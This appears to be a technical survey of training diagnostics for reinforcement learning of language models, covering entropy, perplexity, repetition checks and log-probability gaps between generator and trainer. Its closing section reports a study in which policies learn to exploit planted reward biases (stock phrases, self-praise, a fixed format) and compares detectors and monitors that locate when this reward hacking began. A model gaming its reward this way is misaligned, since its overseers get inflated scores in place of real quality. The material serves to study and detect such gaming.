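Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped at first, then climbed back and stayed near that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. This contradicts the idea that a model must lose entropy to perform better. It does not contradict the fitted curve, which covers only runs without such a bonus.

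They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, the correlations with average accuracy would be strongly negative.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy over 64 attempts | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
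| LiveCodeBench (code) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only the coding benchmark shows the expected relation, even though the training data was all mathematics. On the mathematics benchmarks, entropy is more consistently linked to how many problems the model can solve at least once in many attempts.

Cui and colleagues' remedies also raised the supposed ceiling. One applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the largest covariances. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library they used, this kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run once that run had levelled off. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

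Adding entropy indiscriminately is less useful. In *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a uniform entropy bonus raised entropy without a corresponding gain in accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which directly minimising entropy improved performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of collapse, based on how many meaningfully different ways of solving a problem the policy still uses. It counts losing this variety as harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems when given many attempts at each, or does worse outside its training distribution. This is closer to what developers care about, but they can't read it from an entropy curve because someone has to group the solutions by meaning.

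### Groups of rollouts with the same reward

Low entropy can also stop GRPO from learning, because if a policy writes nearly the same response to a prompt every time, the responses tend to all pass or all fail, which leaves all the advantages at zero.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how often this happens. If each of g rollouts passes independently with probability p, the share of groups with no difference in reward is

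$$(1-p)^g+p^g$$

and the expected variance of a pass-or-fail reward within a group is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. With eight rollouts, half of the groups provide no signal when p is 0.083, and 85% provide none when p is 0.02.

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two code models on worked solutions for one to six passes through the data, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint. The results are averages over three random seeds. "Solved in ten" is the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct. The last column uses more attempts per problem than the column before it.

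| Model and passes | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Accuracy before GRPO | Solved in ten, peak during GRPO | Solved in ten, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 → 0.597 |
| Qwen 3B, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 → 0.643 |
| Qwen 3B, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 → 0.594 |
| Qwen 3B, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 → 0.566 |
| Qwen 3B, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 → 0.553 |
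| DeepSeek 6.7B, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 → 0.841 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 → 0.875 |

On Qwen, longer supervised training lowered entropy and raised accuracy, but the checkpoint with the highest accuracy did worst under GRPO. On DeepSeek, entropy also fell by half, yet GRPO worked about equally well from every checkpoint. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy was always well above 0.083, while in one run the accuracy of the most heavily trained Qwen model fell to 0.020 by step 200.

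This account explains why a policy might fail to recover, but not why its accuracy fell so far. By the same formula, only about 19% of that Qwen model's groups lacked a signal at the start. The formula also applies to a single prompt, but Aphale and Liu used accuracy averaged over problems. If DeepSeek's first checkpoint had solved every problem at its average rate of 0.351, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded 98.7% of the time instead of 83.8%. Its success rate must have varied between problems, so the share of its groups without a signal was probably higher than the 3% they calculate. The effect on Qwen is also smaller in the larger samples, where the first and last checkpoints differ by 0.04 after GRPO.

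Aphale and Liu propose two alarms. The first flags a checkpoint whose entropy is below 0.18 nats before GRPO, and the second flags a run whose entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. In the runs used to calibrate these alarms, the first flagged the 1.9-pass checkpoint, which had the best result after GRPO, and both missed the 3.8-pass checkpoint, which had the second-worst result. The thresholds would not apply to a curve averaged over whole rollouts, because Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the start of the response.

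Artificially raising entropy with label smoothing did not rescue the worst checkpoint. This form of supervised training leaves a little probability on every token in the vocabulary. It raised accuracy before GRPO to 0.600, but the peak share of problems solved in ten attempts was only 0.214. Putting probability on arbitrary tokens makes rollouts more varied, but not in useful ways.

### Reward collapse with rising entropy

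Entropy rose during collapse, instead of falling, in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics and question answering, in four combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they deliberately chose DAPO settings that made training collapse, which they defined as the reward falling by more than half within 50 steps and staying down for at least ten. Collapse occurred between about step 160 and step 600, and each time entropy rose sharply as the reward fell.

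Penalising likely tokens can cause such a rise. In the three-token example, lowering the likely token's score raised entropy from 0.80 to 0.94 nats. Wrong rollouts contain many tokens that the policy considers likely, and GRPO penalises all of them. If these updates outweigh the ones that concentrate probability, the policy samples improbable tokens more often. More of its rollouts may then fail, which leads to further penalties.

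To test whether the rise in entropy contributes to collapse, YSS and colleagues estimated each token update's effect on entropy from the token distribution and the advantage. Before collapse, the running total of these estimates had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 with the measured entropy. They then discarded the updates with the largest predicted increases in entropy, and training remained stable in all four settings. When they also discarded the updates with the largest predicted decreases, collapse came earlier than with no filter. For Gemma on MATH-500, it came at about step 250 instead of step 500.

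Both filters discard training signal, so less training can't explain why the first one helped. The experiment is therefore good evidence that entropy growth contributes to collapse in these settings. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, since every baseline run was chosen because it collapsed. Entropy also rose for a time in Jin and colleagues' run with the adaptive bonus, while accuracy improved.

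Training settings partly determine whether entropy rises or falls. Jin and colleagues found that entropy rose instead of falling when they let a token's probability increase by 28% instead of 20% before clipping the update. Entropy changed faster in either direction when they made more updates per batch of rollouts. Cui and colleagues used the 20% limit, while YSS and colleagues made four updates per batch. But Aphale and Liu also used the 28% limit, and entropy fell in their Qwen runs, so the starting model and data must matter too. Before treating a rise or fall in entropy as unusual, a developer needs a baseline from a similar run that went well.

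### A sudden widening in the range of entropies

Average entropy can also stay fairly steady while individual responses change greatly. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) trained four models with two rewards that ignored whether the answer was correct, one penalising the response's length and the other its total entropy. In most runs, accuracy rose at first, as more responses finished within the limit of about 4,000 tokens, and later collapsed.

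The researchers grouped tokens by how their entropy changed during training, then calculated the average entropy of each group's tokens in each response. With two groups, these averages make each response a point on a plane, and the researchers measured the area of the smallest convex shape enclosing all the points so far. This area grew suddenly around the time of collapse. A few outliers don't account for the growth, because when it was fastest, a median of 47% of the new responses lay outside the area covered by all earlier ones. The timing hardly changed when the researchers used three groups or removed the most extreme responses.

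The expansion coincided with the sharp drop in accuracy in most runs and followed it in the rest, so it gave no advance warning of collapse. Zhang and colleagues present it as retrospective. Their method also forms the groups from each token's entropy over the whole run, so developers could not apply it unchanged during training. The result is further limited because both rewards encourage useless responses if training continues long enough. The range expanded more slowly under an ordinary correctness reward.

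### Telling convergence from collapse

Falling entropy is more informative when reward has also stopped improving. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, built a rollback rule on this combination. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer research questions using text and images, with up to 75 rounds of searches and other tool calls. Their rule requires a drop in entropy and a plateau in the answer score over the same period:

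$$\bar H(u)\le\bar H(u-w)-\delta_H,\qquad \bar a(u-w)-\delta_a\le\bar a(u)\le\bar a(u-w)+\delta_a$$

Here H̄ and ā are moving averages of entropy and of an AI judge's score for the answers, u is the current update, and w is the window length. The thresholds δ<sub>H</sub> and δ<sub>a</sub> define what counts as a large drop in entropy and a flat score. Both conditions must hold for a set number of consecutive checks. The score excludes the reward's bonuses and penalties for behaviour such as repeated searches, so changes in those can't hide a plateau.

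When the rule triggers, the software restores the policy and the optimiser from the last checkpoint before the collapse, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a 25% lower learning rate. In the reported run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation accuracy was higher than in the original continuation.

Tai and colleagues distinguish convergence, in which the policy has little left to gain, from premature collapse, in which it has become too narrow to find better strategies. Entropy can fall and the score can flatten in both cases, so the curves alone aren't always enough to tell them apart. If the run resumed after the rollback gets past the plateau, the policy had not converged. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the new settings might be wrong.

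The evidence comes from one rollback in one run. The learning rate changed along with the entropy bonus, so the improvement can't be attributed to entropy alone. A false alarm would also waste time, since generating the rollouts for five steps took about two hours at the average speed of the later stages. The rule could miss a collapse like those in Cui and colleagues' runs, where most of the entropy disappeared while accuracy was still rising. By the time accuracy levelled off, there may have been too little entropy left for a large drop.

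### Perplexity under the policy and under another model

A policy's perplexity on its own rollouts adds little to an entropy curve. When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the expected negative log-probability of that token is the distribution's entropy. The logarithm of the perplexity therefore estimates average entropy along the rollouts, and it falls whenever the policy becomes more confident.

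Repetition also lowers perplexity, because a model that has written the same phrase several times assigns a high probability to repeating it. Suppose a response has 100 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 1 nat, followed by 300 tokens of repeated text at 0.02 nats. The average for the whole response is 0.265 nats. Its perplexity is 1.30, compared with 2.72 for the ordinary part, even though three quarters of the response is useless repetition.

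Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, measured both changes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four rewards based on its own confidence and compared the results with GRPO, which used real tests. The perplexities below are calculated from their log-probabilities.

| | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
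|---|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-probability (nats) | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | 2.86 | 1.11–1.23 | 2.51 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Of the four runs with a confidence reward, the best reached 16.6% on new coding problems at step 30, but all four later levelled off or declined, and the worst was at 9.3% by step 200. Responses also became much shorter. The experiment shows that a policy can assign much higher probability to its own text while solving fewer problems. Because these runs rewarded low perplexity, they don't show how often falling perplexity accompanies failure in ordinary training.

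Self-perplexity can also become less useful for separating good responses from bad ones. In the GRPO experiments by Jin, Gao and colleagues, the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses both rose, and the gap between them narrowed. The effect was stronger in runs where entropy fell further.

Scoring the rollouts with a separate, frozen model adds information. If that model is the reference model, the average negative log-probability per token is the policy's entropy plus its KL divergence from the reference. For example, if the average is 0.2 nats under the policy and 1.5 under the reference, the perplexities are 1.22 and 4.48, and the policy assigns high probability to text that the reference model would rarely produce. That text could be gibberish or a format that the developers wanted the policy to learn. Runs that compute KL divergence already have both sets of log-probabilities.

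A separate model is not much help with repetition, because it also finds repeated text easy to predict. Data compression can fill this gap:

| Change in the rollouts | Perplexity under the policy | Perplexity under a separate model | Compressed size relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident but otherwise ordinary text | Falls | Changes little or falls | Changes little |
| Unusual text that the policy has learned to favour | Falls | Rises | Changes little |
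| Repeated phrases | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Nearly random tokens | Rises | Rises | Rises |

These are typical patterns, and none of them measures whether the text is true, so a fluent answer with invented facts can have normal values in every column.

### Repetition and rare-token checks in ZAYA1-8B

Zyphra used compression in this way while training ZAYA1-8B, since reward and KL curves don't reflect what the rollouts contain. Washbourne and colleagues describe the check:

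1. The software stores each rollout's token IDs as bytes and divides them into chunks with a fixed number of tokens. It merges a short final chunk with the one before it.
2. It compresses the chunks in order with LZ77, an algorithm that replaces a sequence it has seen recently with a pointer to the earlier copy. The algorithm looks back 1,024 bytes and keeps this history from one chunk to the next.
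3. It subtracts a fixed overhead from each chunk's compressed size and divides the result by the chunk's original size.
4. It flags the rollout if the ratio for any chunk is below 0.05, which means that the chunk has shrunk to less than a twentieth of its size.
5. It sets a flagged rollout's reward to zero before calculating advantages, even if the final answer is correct.

Using chunks lets the check find a loop in the middle of a long response, where a ratio for the whole response might hide it. Zeroing the reward before computing the advantages can also make training discourage a repetitive rollout instead of reinforcing it. For example, if two of eight rollouts are correct and one of those two is repetitive, the repetitive rollout's advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.38 under GRPO's usual formula.

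If each token ID takes four bytes, the check's 1,024-byte history holds 256 tokens, so it would miss a repeated passage longer than that. Washbourne and colleagues call the threshold conservative but do not report how many useful responses it rejected. Because the check affects the reward, a policy could learn to vary its repeated text just enough to pass. Fewer flags would then not prove that repetition had stopped, and developers would still need to read some rollouts.

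A second statistic is meant to detect gibberish. The software calculates the share of each rollout's tokens whose IDs are in the top 10% of the tokenizer's range, and repeats this for the top 5%, 2% and 1%. High IDs are a rough proxy for unusual tokens. ZAYA1-8B's vocabulary has 262,272 tokens, so the widest band covers about 26,000 of them. Washbourne and colleagues write that a rising share often precedes other signs of failure, though they give no figures for how often or how early. They monitor this statistic but do not use it to change the reward. That is sensible, because prompts that call for specialised symbols or a less common language could raise the share even when nothing is wrong.

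## Log-probability gaps between generation and training software

Entropy, perplexity and KL curves all start from token log-probabilities, and in most reinforcement learning systems two different programs compute these. An inference engine such as vLLM writes the rollouts one token at a time. A training framework such as FSDP or Megatron then processes each finished rollout in a single pass and computes the gradients. Given the same weights and the same text, the two programs return slightly different probabilities. For a sampled token y<sub>t</sub> with preceding text h<sub>t</sub>, the gap is

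$$\delta_t=\ln\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid h_t)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t\mid h_t)$$

Here π<sub>train</sub> and π<sub>gen</sub> are the same policy as computed by the trainer and the generator. With exact arithmetic, the gap would always be zero.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The generator produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the trainer assigned nearly the same probabilities as the generator to most of these tokens. But where the generator produced "that", the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of 0.56.

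### Where the gap comes from

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a 4-bit number format that has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Models usually run in finer formats such as the 16-bit BF16, but each probability depends on a long chain of additions. The generator and the trainer divide this work among processors differently because each is set up for its own task.

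Removing most of these differences does little to reduce the gap. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in one program and changed one setting at a time, such as the batch size. These changes shifted the program's log-probabilities by 95–99% of the usual gap between trainer and generator. In a system with no gap, they changed one input number for one token by the smallest possible amount, and the log-probabilities of the tokens after it shifted by 69–91% of the usual gap.

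Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A rounding error can make the router choose a different sub-network and change the output a lot. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found far more extreme gaps in such a model than in an ordinary one. Developers can also accept a wider gap to save time, by storing the generator's weights in fewer bits or running it on weights a few updates old.

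### Shifts that training did not cause

Suppose the generator gives a token a log-probability of −1.00 and the trainer gives it −1.02 on the same weights. An update then raises the trainer's figure to −1.01. The token has become more probable, but subtracting the generator's old figure from the trainer's new one gives −0.01, which looks like a fall.

Errors of this size are normal. Zhu and colleagues compared tokens of equal entropy and found that the median gap was 65–96% of the median change from one training step. Averaging over many tokens removes only part of the error, because the average of δ<sub>t</sub> over the generator's text is negative, as in the ZAYA1-8B incident, and equals −KL(π<sub>gen</sub> ‖ π<sub>train</sub>). In normal training, this one-sided part was only 7–10% of the average absolute gap. But it has the same sign throughout a response, so a long response can appear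 to have lost log-probability when the policy has not changed.

The gap also depends on how confident the policy is. If p and q are the trainer's and the generator's probabilities for a token, and ε is the difference between their log-odds, Yu, Zhao and colleagues show that

$$\frac{p}{q}=1+(1-p)(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

Researchers found that the spread of ε hardly varies with confidence. With ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.001 for a token with p = 0.99 and 1.095 for one with p = 0.1. If entropy rises during training, the average gap can therefore grow even if the two programs match as closely as before.

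### How a small gap biases the updates

Policy-gradient training assumes that rollouts come from the same distribution whose gradient the trainer computes. The gap makes the two distributions slightly different, so the training is off-policy. Marek and Ryabinin illustrate the effect with a task in which every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Without a gap, the updates would cancel on average, but the gap adds an average push on each token's score proportional to q − p, the generator's probability for the token minus the trainer's. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.51 and the trainer gives it 0.50, training pushes the token's score up by an average amount proportional to 0.01.

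This moves the trainer toward the generator. The software then copies the new weights into the generator, and if rounding still favours the same token, the next update raises that token's probability again. The error can build up for as long as training continues. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, weakens this drift but does not remove it, because the expected advantage partway through a response is usually not zero.

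### A gap that widened as accuracy collapsed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, tracked the gap while training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. They used the mean absolute difference in response log-perplexity, which for a batch of N responses is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_t\delta_{i,t}\Big|$$

Their log-perplexity is the negative sum of a response's token log-probabilities, without the usual division by length, so it can rise just because responses get longer. Summing also lets token-level gaps between the generation and training software cancel within a response when they have opposite signs.

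In the 4-billion-parameter model, this measure rose sharply near step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed, so it gave little or no warning. Response length had surged much earlier, around step 110, from about 1,000 tokens to at least 3,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the response length. Tripling the length therefore raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow much less.

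Reducing the learning rate from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> kept the gap small but slowed learning from the start. The proposed schedule instead keeps the initial rate for a set number of steps, then halves it at intervals of the same length until it reaches a tenth of the initial rate. The best interval was about 1.8 times the step at which length surged, or 204 steps for the smaller model and 160 for the larger. Both runs became stable and reached higher peak accuracy. With an interval of 250 steps, the smaller model still collapsed, but later. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models in one family, and length also grows in many healthy runs, so the factor is only a starting point for tuning.

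### Cause or result

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the gap comes from the optimisation and not just from fixed rounding noise, because smaller updates kept it from growing. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. If so, the gap would be partly a result of instability, though it could also be a cause.

Testing for a causal role requires removing the gap and changing nothing else. The zero-mismatch study did this with VeXact, a generator that shares the trainer's code and adds numbers in the same order, so that the log-probabilities match to the last bit. Zhu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own system, UniMatch. Both groups trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same mathematics problems with a simple policy-gradient method:

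| Comparison and measure | Ordinary generator, before → after decline | Exactly matched generator |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact, training reward | 0.574 → 0.255 | 0.753 |
| VeXact, AIME 2024 reward | 0.293 → 0.067 | 0.534 |
| UniMatch, AIME 2024 accuracy | 34.3% → 2.2% | 36.7% |

This is strong evidence that the gap helped cause these collapses. Each row compares single runs, but two independent systems gave the same result, and VeXact also kept GRPO stable on a 1.7-billion-parameter model across three random seeds. The findings on learning rate are compatible with this because, in Marek and Ryabinin's account, a small gap biases each update and the bias accumulates, so smaller updates would slow the accumulation.

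In Zhu and colleagues' runs with an ordinary generator, the gap at equal entropy began to rise 12–28 steps before the reward and the gradient size changed. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) also found that the gap grew before collapse and stayed bounded in stable runs. A growing gap is therefore a plausible early warning, although the lead in Zhu and colleagues' runs was short.

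The usual KL curve can fail to show the problem. In one of the GRPO runs without VeXact, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the KL estimates between the old and new policies stayed nearly flat. The trainer had computed both sets of log-probabilities, so the estimates did not include the gap between its log-probabilities and the generator's.

Training methods differ in how large a gap they tolerate. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 0.0008 nats per token between an ordinary vLLM generator and the trainer for a 7-billion-parameter model. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, broke down at about 12 times that gap, and GRPO at about 60 times. On-policy distillation, in which a fixed teacher model scores every token the student writes, tolerated more than 200 times that gap. These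 runs lasted only 200 steps, so they don't show that 0.0008 is safe for longer training. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary run collapsed only after peaking near step 220.

### Average and extreme gaps

A small average difference can hide a few tokens to which the two programs assign very different probabilities. During reinforcement learning of a model that handles text, images and audio, *LongCat-Next* (2026) found tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generator and only about 0.01 in the trainer. The other tokens in the same responses typically differed by about 0.001. If one token in a 1,000-token response differs by 0.39 and the rest by 0.001, the average difference is 0.0014, which is still close to the typical 0.001.

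When the generation software samples a token that the trainer's version of the policy would rarely write, the rest of the response depends on that token. The LongCat-Next developers counted the responses in each batch that had at least one token whose probability differed by more than 0.4 between the two systems. The count rose together with entropy and gradient size, and reward eventually fell. Capping the weight of mismatched tokens delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps, whereas filtering the data by each token's probability difference prevented the collapse. The filtering result supports their view that a few tokens often trigger the collapse, but the rising count alone would not, because instability could also produce more extreme tokens.

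The largest probability gap in a batch is a poor warning sign because it can start close to its maximum of 1. In the FP16 study, some tokens already differed by 0.9 or more under the initial policy. The share of tokens whose gap exceeds a fixed threshold is more useful, because it can keep rising and does not grow merely because responses are longer.

### Close agreement in ZAYA1-8B, and its cost elsewhere

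Washbourne and colleagues reduced the gap in ZAYA1-8B, also a mixture-of-experts model, by running the same sensitive operations in 32-bit arithmetic in both programs and having the trainer reuse the generator's routing choices. They compared the programs on 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, with up to about 4,000 tokens per response. The KL divergence was 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the correlation between the two sets of token probabilities was above 0.9996. Without the 32-bit operations, agreement was much worse and training became unstable.

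This KL is about a sixth of the 0.0008 that Yu, Wang and colleagues measured on a different model. It is a useful example of good agreement, but not a safety threshold. Even a divergence this small adds up to about 0.5 nats over 4,000 tokens, and a handful of extreme tokens would not show up in either the KL or the correlation.

Exact agreement can slow training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a training step with VeXact took 7 to 11 times as long as an ordinary one, while UniMatch took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long. A less compute-intensive option is to switch from BF16 to FP16, which rounds more finely. In the FP16 study, this greatly reduced the gap and stabilised training, but Zhang, Li and colleagues still saw a collapse in FP16.

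Other remedies correct the update but leave the gap in place. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's update by p/q, up to a cap. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, it delayed the collapse by only 20 steps, but the zero-mismatch study combined it with a rule that discards badly mismatched responses and came close to VeXact's results. Marek and Ryabinin's score centering subtracts the gap's average effect on the update. These corrections may stabilize a run, but any log-ratio between the two programs still includes the gap.

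### Comparing the programs on identical weights

Developers should compare the two programs on identical weights before interpreting a log-ratio as a change in the model. They can generate rollouts before the first update, save the generator's log-probabilities and have the trainer score the same tokens. The average of −δ<sub>t</sub> estimates the KL divergence between the programs. The average absolute gap, the total gap per response and the share of tokens with large probability differences show discrepancies that this average can miss. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) warns that a calculation in the model's own precision cannot measure such small divergences, so the comparison needs a higher-precision number format.

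The 8-bit generator that broke REINFORCE in Yu, Wang and colleagues' tests had a gap of about 0.01 nats per token from the training software, with no change in the policy. A policy that learned to put an overrated stock phrase in every 300-token answer would have about the same KL divergence from its starting model. A reader could not tell the two cases apart from a curve that mixed log-probabilities from the two programs.

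The comparison takes little compute. Yu, Wang and colleagues used a similar one to screen six generator configurations against an ordinary vLLM generator, with 32 responses for each, in 24 minutes on one GPU. However, in configurations that had passed, the gap grew during training to as much as 1.68 times the initial estimate, so developers need to repeat the comparison at later checkpoints, each time with the same weights in both programs.

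Developers can measure what the policy has learned by taking both the old and the new log-probabilities from the trainer and using the generator only to supply the text. Some rounding noise will remain, since even two runs of the same program can give different results. These errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they partly cancel over a response instead of building up with its length.

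## How well the signals identify reward hacking

A change in length, KL divergence or perplexity does not by itself show that a policy is hacking its reward, even if the change is measured correctly. Most of the evidence so far comes from runs that researchers already knew had gone wrong, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs runs in which researchers have established, without using the signal, that the policy is hacking its reward. They can do this, for example, by planting a flaw in the reward and counting how often the policy exploits it. They also need to know when the hacking began, so that they can measure the delay before the alarm. The test should include healthy runs with the same model and settings, because if every run contained hacking, a detector that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score. Researchers should fix the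 alarm rule in advance and report misses, false alarms and delay together.

Healthy runs matter most when hacking is rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 checkpoints are hacked, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of the hacked checkpoints and 10% of the healthy ones:

| | Hacked | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are right. In general, if p is the share of hacked checkpoints, s the alarm's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

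$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

In a test set where half the checkpoints are hacked, 90% of the same alarms would be correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative at the lower rate of hacking, where only 0.6% of the checkpoints without an alarm are hacked.

Errors in these signals tend to persist, so requiring two alarms in a row helps less than it would if the errors were independent. If a healthy policy has learned to write fuller answers, a length alarm will go off at every later checkpoint. With independent errors, requiring two alarms would lower sensitivity to 81% and the false-positive rate to 1%, so 81% of alarms would be right.

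### Planted biases with a known onset

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, an environment that meets several of these requirements. In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores each response against written criteria. CHERRL plants a bias by adding a second judge, which gives a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response has a chosen feature. The software records the two judges' scores separately, so the researchers can see how much of the reward comes from the bias.

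The experiments used four reward biases, which favoured particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO once for each bias on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical). The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, all except friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to learn to exploit the bonus in the time available.

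To define the onset of hacking, they tracked two quantities, each averaged over five training steps:

- The reward gap is the average difference between the biased score and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the responses earn it.
- Shortcut prevalence is the share of the highest-scoring responses that contain the planted feature, according to fixed text patterns.

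The onset is the first step at which the gap and the prevalence both reach their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the prevalence. They took the most common result as the reference and the earliest and latest results as a range.

This definition marks the point where the shortcut becomes common, whether or not the clean score falls. On the benchmark closest to their training task, all six hacked models scored lower than a model trained without the bias. But two of them, trained on HealthBench with the word and friendly-phrase biases, still scored slightly above the starting model, at 44.4 and 43.2 compared with 42.8. An alarm triggered only by a score below the starting model's would have missed both.

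Reward hacking began later when the planted feature rarely accompanied good answers early in training. The clearest case was self-praise, where hacking began at steps 460 and 478. The friendly phrases and favoured words accompanied good answers more often, and hacking with them began between steps 68 and 116. Early hacking may be harder to see in aggregate curves because length and perplexity also shift early in healthy runs.

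### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether AI detectors could find the onset of reward hacking from the prompts, responses and combined scores, without the two judges' separate scores. Their agent compares early and late checkpoints, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it appears and narrows the search to the steps where it spreads. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and evaluates each step separately. The monitor also receives the policy's reasoning, but not the scores.

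| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code with Claude Haiku | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 150 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 331 | 283 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | 100 | Missed |
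| HealthBench, friendly phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | 101 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | 158 | Missed |
| Total distance from reference | | 120 | 198 | 420 | 217 over three runs |

The detection agent came closest overall. Most of its error came from the format run, where the shortcut spread gradually and the agent's answer was still within the range. The fixed monitor missed the same three runs with and without access to the scores. The detection agent, the fixed monitor and one of the Claude Code versions all used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, so the search method accounts for much of the difference. A friendly closing sentence that looks harmless in a single response becomes suspicious when most high-scoring responses end with it and few did so 50 steps earlier.

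These results do not show that the agent could give an early warning. It had the whole log, including later steps where the shortcut was obvious, and was asked to work out when the hacking had begun. The published comparison also leaves out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The agent costs about five cents per run, so cost would not prevent using it on runs without hacking too.

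### Which of the planted biases length could reveal

The study reports no results for response length, KL divergence, entropy or perplexity, even in its appendices, but its planted features allow an estimate of what a length curve could show.

If self-praise or a friendly closing adds a 20-token sentence to a 400-token answer, average length rises by only four tokens, or 1%, when a fifth of the answers contain the sentence. It rises by 5% when every answer does, and a run without reward hacking could easily show the same increase. Replacing ordinary words with favoured ones need not change the length at all, while a three-part format could make answers longer or shorter. KL divergence might not help either, since a policy can adopt a stock phrase with little drift. Counting phrases that have become common in high-scoring responses would be a more direct check for biases toward favoured words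 and closing phrases.

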